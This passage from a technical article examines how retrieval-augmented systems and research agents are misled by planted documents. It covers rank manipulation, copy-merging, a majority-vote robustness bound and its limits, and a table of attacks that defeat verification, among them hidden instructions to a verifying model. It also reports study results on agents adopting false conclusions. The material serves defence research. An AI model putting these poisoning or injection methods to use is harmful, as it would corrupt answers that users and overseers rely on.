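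Papers disagree about how hard it is for attackers to manipulate search rank. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) treats it as difficult, and when several consistent sets of documents exist, it prefers the set with the higher-ranked ones. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, list search optimisation and paid placement among the realistic ways to take the top position. The difficulty probably depends on how the rank is calculated. A large search engine uses many signals besides the text, but a private system that ranks by embedding similarity uses the score that PoisonedRAG manipulates.

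Crawl dates should be handled in code, not in the prompt. In the study by Oh and colleagues, open models mistook collection dates for evidence of what was current, so adding first-seen dates to each passage could introduce a new error.

### Counting origins instead of pages

A program can guard against false majorities by merging pages with nearly the same wording, allowing each publisher one vote, and flagging groups of agreeing pages that all first appeared within a few days. An attacker can evade all three checks by rewording each copy and spreading the copies over several sites and months. The copy detection methods developed by database researchers look for shared mistakes across many items, so they are poorly suited to catching a site set up to plant a single false parking fee.

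Merging copies can also remove genuine support. Schuster and colleagues warn that deduplication is harder in real collections than in their tables and shouldn't ignore who the sources are. If the city and the national press agency publish the same sentence, merging the two into one anonymous copy removes the evidence that the city confirmed it.

### Answers from isolated passages

Some defences limit how much any single passage can affect the final answer. In RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model answers from each passage separately and a program combines the answers. A planted passage can then change only one of those answers.

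With a simple majority vote, that limit gives a guarantee. Suppose $a$ passages support the leading answer and $b$ support the runner-up. An attacker who replaces $m$ passages can at worst take $m$ votes from the leader and give them to the runner-up, so the result stays the same if

$$a - b > 2m.$$

If eight of ten passages give 2.00 euros and two give 2.50, 2.00 leads by six votes. Replacing any two passages can't change the answer, but replacing three could produce a tie.

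The guarantee has four limits.

- It holds only while the attacker controls at most $m$ of the retrieved passages, and nobody can measure $m$. An attacker who can publish six pages defeats a system built to withstand two.
- It protects the answer that the system would have given without the attack, which may be wrong. If the eight pages are out of date, the certified fee is too.
- With only two passages that disagree, the lead is zero and nothing is certain.
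- Voting discards valid minorities, such as the one page that covers the outer parking zone.

RobustRAG also takes one model call per passage, which *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticises. *PRA-RAG* instead combines passages at the retrieval stage and bounds how far poisoned ones can shift the meaning of the result. *ReliabilityRAG* handles large result sets by sampling smaller groups, in which higher-ranked documents are more likely to appear.

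Bounds of this kind can stop applying even at low poison counts. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a defence that splits text into parts, and lists which settings meet a sufficient condition for its robustness. With a poison count of three, none of the listed settings, which go up to 15 parts, meets the condition. An attack might still fail in those settings, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

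Reading documents separately protects a system only if the way it combines them limits each one's influence. Li and colleagues, who built the DRQA benchmark, also propose a method that predicts each next word from every document separately, then favours the document that seems sufficient to answer the question and yields the most confident prediction. This gave the best average results on their benchmarks. However, a planted page that states its false fee plainly would score well on both sufficiency and confidence, and the method doesn't limit the damage such a page could do.

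### Attacks that also defeat full verification

Full verification exposes many planted documents, but each kind of attack has a version that it can't catch.

| Attack | What exposes it | When verification fails too |
|---|---|---|
| An old text with a new date | An earlier archived copy | No archive has the text |
| A new page with a false value | An independent source, such as the city's tariff | No other source covers the fact |
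| Many agreeing pages | Tracing the claim to its origin | The pages cite one another and the trail ends at the attacker |
| A false page from a hijacked official account | A second official record | The account holds the only record, and its signature is valid |
| Planted pages that fill the search results | A separate search | The verifier reads only what the first search returned |
| Hidden instructions to the model | A check by a program or a person | The verifier is a model and follows them |

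Verifiers often fail even when they could find the correct information. Shah and Ozgur built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people, laws and products, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Agents could search and read almost without limit. When the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The true articles were still available, and several supported the right answer. GPT-5 made only 6.61 tool calls per question, up from 6.45, and its stated confidence stayed high. In a small comparison on one of the webs, people scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more carefully.

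Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that write reports after long searches. They planted documents that supported a false conclusion and counted how many reports endorsed it. With one planted document, 54.7% of reports did, compared with none when nothing was planted. Planting more documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three, so checking whether the sources in a majority are independent would have prevented little of the harm. The planted documents' position in the search results also made little difference, which suggests that GPT-5's collapse was due more to the content of the false article than to its place at the top.

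The document's presentation mattered more. Reports adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the document looked like a research paper and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, planted documents succeeded 54% of the time when attributed to high-authority institutions and 8% when attributed to low-authority ones, so an attacker who can forge the attribution is much more likely to succeed.

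Timing mattered most. A document present from the start succeeded 40.5% of the time, while one that arrived just before the agent wrote its report succeeded 85.5% of the time, presumably because the agent did no further research that could contradict it.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had each identified as false. Three of those models also powered the research agents that adopted the false conclusions, so a model could reject a document when asked about it directly and still rely on it during a longer task. They tested prompting one agent to verify evidence throughout, checking the finished report claim by claim, and doing both. Adoption fell from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model and the defence. For one model, combining the defences worked less well than using either one alone, possibly because the final check searched the same collection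 and found the planted document again.
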